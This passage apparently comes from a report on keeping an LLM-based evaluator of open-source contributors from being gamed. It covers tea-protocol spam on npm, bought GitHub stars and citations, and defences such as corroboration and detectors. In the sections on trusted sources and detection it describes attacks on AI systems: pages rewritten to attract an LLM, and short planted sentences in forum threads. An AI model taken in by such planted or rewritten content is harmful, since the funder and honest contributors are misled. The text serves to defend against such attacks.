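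Most of these went to npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. The security company Phylum saw the number of new packages there rise to more than seven times the usual 500 to 1,000 a day. Veracode's *Digital Detritus*, which Phylum first published, describes one package, far-web3-neck, that had 7,721 dependents. Spammers had made it and others like it by copying existing packages and giving the copies random names. The tokens had no value yet, so people were doing this for points that might be worth something later.

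The counts rose quickly, although researchers were not all counting the same thing:

| Date | Finding |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | Sonatype reports about 15,000 spam packages |
| August 2024 | Phylum estimates that 613,000 to 667,000 of 890,000 new npm packages were spam |
| March 2025 | Wyss and colleagues find up to 207,101 likely spam packages |
| November 2025 | Amazon reports more than 150,000 |

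The first figure comes from Sonatype's *Devs flood npm with 15,000 packages to reward themselves with Tea 'tokens'* and the second from DevClass' *Npm overflowing with Tea spam*. In *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign*, AWS describes exponential growth since 2024. That is doubtful, because Wyss and colleagues had found more packages eight months earlier. Burckhardt (2025) also writes in *Another Round of TEA Protocol Spam Floods npm* that the security company Socket had been tracking the same activity for nearly two years. Part of the rise from 15,000 to 150,000 probably came from better detection.

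Wyss and colleagues classed 98.6% of the 50,953 npm packages registered with tea as likely spam. They counted a package as spam if it was created in 2024 or later and had no more than 350 downloads a week, which automated programs alone can produce. This rule would also catch honest new packages that nobody had started using, so the true share may be somewhat lower. Only seven of the registered packages had at least 100,000 downloads a week.

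In November 2025 tea stopped paying rewards for the affected period and promised redesigned anti-spam rules. Howell said the protocol would cut the spammers' rewards. There is little public sign of the redesign. Apart from work on copies of other projects' blockchain software, tea's public code received only five changes in the next three months and none after that. The token finally launched in June 2026 and lost 75% of its value in the first hour of official trading.

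Registries that had never agreed to take part had to clean up the spam. RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, had to block accounts and tighten its limits on publishing. Other funders that use download counts or dependencies as evidence may also have to deal with the spam, since 93.8% of the packages that Wyss and colleagues flagged were still on npm in March 2025.

An LLM judge that opened the far-web3-neck package might have noticed that it was a copy. But an evaluator that has to score thousands of packages may read only a summary and a few numbers, where 7,721 dependents would look impressive. A spammer could also use an LLM to make each copy look original.

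### Bought stars and invented citations

People also inflate numbers when no reward scheme is involved. Users of GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, can give a project a star to show that they like it. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, He, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for accounts with suspicious starring patterns between 2019 and 2024. Most of the fake stars promoted short-lived projects that contained malware or tried to steal passwords. Where projects seemed to have bought stars to attract users, the benefit lasted less than two months, which would still be long enough to influence a funding round.

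Academic records can be manipulated in the same way. In 2010 the computer scientist Cyril Labbé invented a researcher called Ike Antkare and used a program to generate about 100 nonsense papers that cited one another. If 100 papers all cite each other, each has 99 citations and their author has an h-index of 99. Google Scholar, Google's free index of academic work, gave Antkare an h-index of 94, higher than Albert Einstein's.

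Google Scholar could still be manipulated years later. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues created another fictional author and bought 50 citations for $300 (*Citation manipulation through citation mills and pre-print servers*, 2025). An evaluator that gives weight to h-indices, as the models in Jinadu and colleagues' pilot did, could score someone too high because of bought citations.

### Trusted sources, corroboration and detection

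A funder could let the evaluator read only websites on an approved list. When Zhang and colleagues removed all user-written pages from the search results, their attack stopped working, but the agents' reports got worse. People discuss restaurants, software and illnesses on forums partly because nobody else covers them in as much detail.

A list of trusted sites would not have stopped the other cases either. npm, GitHub and Google Scholar would be on almost any such list, but people were able to put the empty packages, fake stars and invented citations there because even generally reliable sites can carry whatever their users upload.

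The funder could instead require independent corroboration, which means accepting a claim only if it appears in sources that did not copy it from each other. Suppose each page has a one in ten chance of repeating a particular false claim. Three independent pages would all repeat it one time in a thousand, but if one person wrote all three, the chance is still one in ten. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that many models do not distinguish well between independent pages and pages that share a source, so the evaluator needs a separate step to check who published each page, when, and where the claim first appeared.

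Both defences are hardest on people whom few sources mention. In an invented example, each of five approved sites has a 60% chance of covering something a well-known developer really did, and a 10% chance of covering the same thing if an unknown developer did it.

| Rule | Well-known developer | Unknown developer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one approved site | 99% | 41% |
| At least two approved sites | 91% | 8% |

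Requiring a second source removes almost none of the evidence about a well-known developer but most of the evidence about an unknown one. The evaluator would be harder to deceive, but it would favour well-known developers more strongly, even without instructions to do so.

Software that detects manipulated pages could make it unnecessary to exclude whole sites. Fact-checking is not enough, because a rewritten page may contain only true statements. The features that make an LLM more likely to use such a page, such as statistics and citations, are also common in good pages. Li and colleagues therefore trained a ranking program on pairs of original and rewritten pages to rank the rewritten ones lower, and gave the LLM written guidance on using the pages that remained. Together, the ranking program and the guidance cut the manipulation's average success rate from 50.32% to 6.20% and preserved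 94.12% of the models' use of honest pages.

That is a strong result, but it applies to whole pages rewritten to attract an AI. Zhang and colleagues found that simple detectors did not reliably spot a short planted sentence in an ordinary thread. A funder would also need to know whose honest pages made up the lost 6%, because losing one page out of 50 hardly matters to a famous developer, but someone with a single page could lose all their evidence.

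A funder could reduce this unfairness by using unapproved pages as leads. If a forum post credits someone with fixing a serious fault, the evaluator could look for the fix in the project's code history, or the funder could ask the people who run the project. The claim would add nothing to the score until someone confirmed it, but a lack of coverage elsewhere would not count against the person.

To decide which claims to confirm first, the funder could rescore each contributor with one page removed at a time. If removing a page lowers the score by more than a point, a person should read that page and check its main claim. Most of these cases would involve little-known contributors, so the funder has to pay for the checks rather than reject anyone who needs one. If 200 out of 1,000 contributors depended on a single page and each check took 15 minutes, the checks would take 50 hours.
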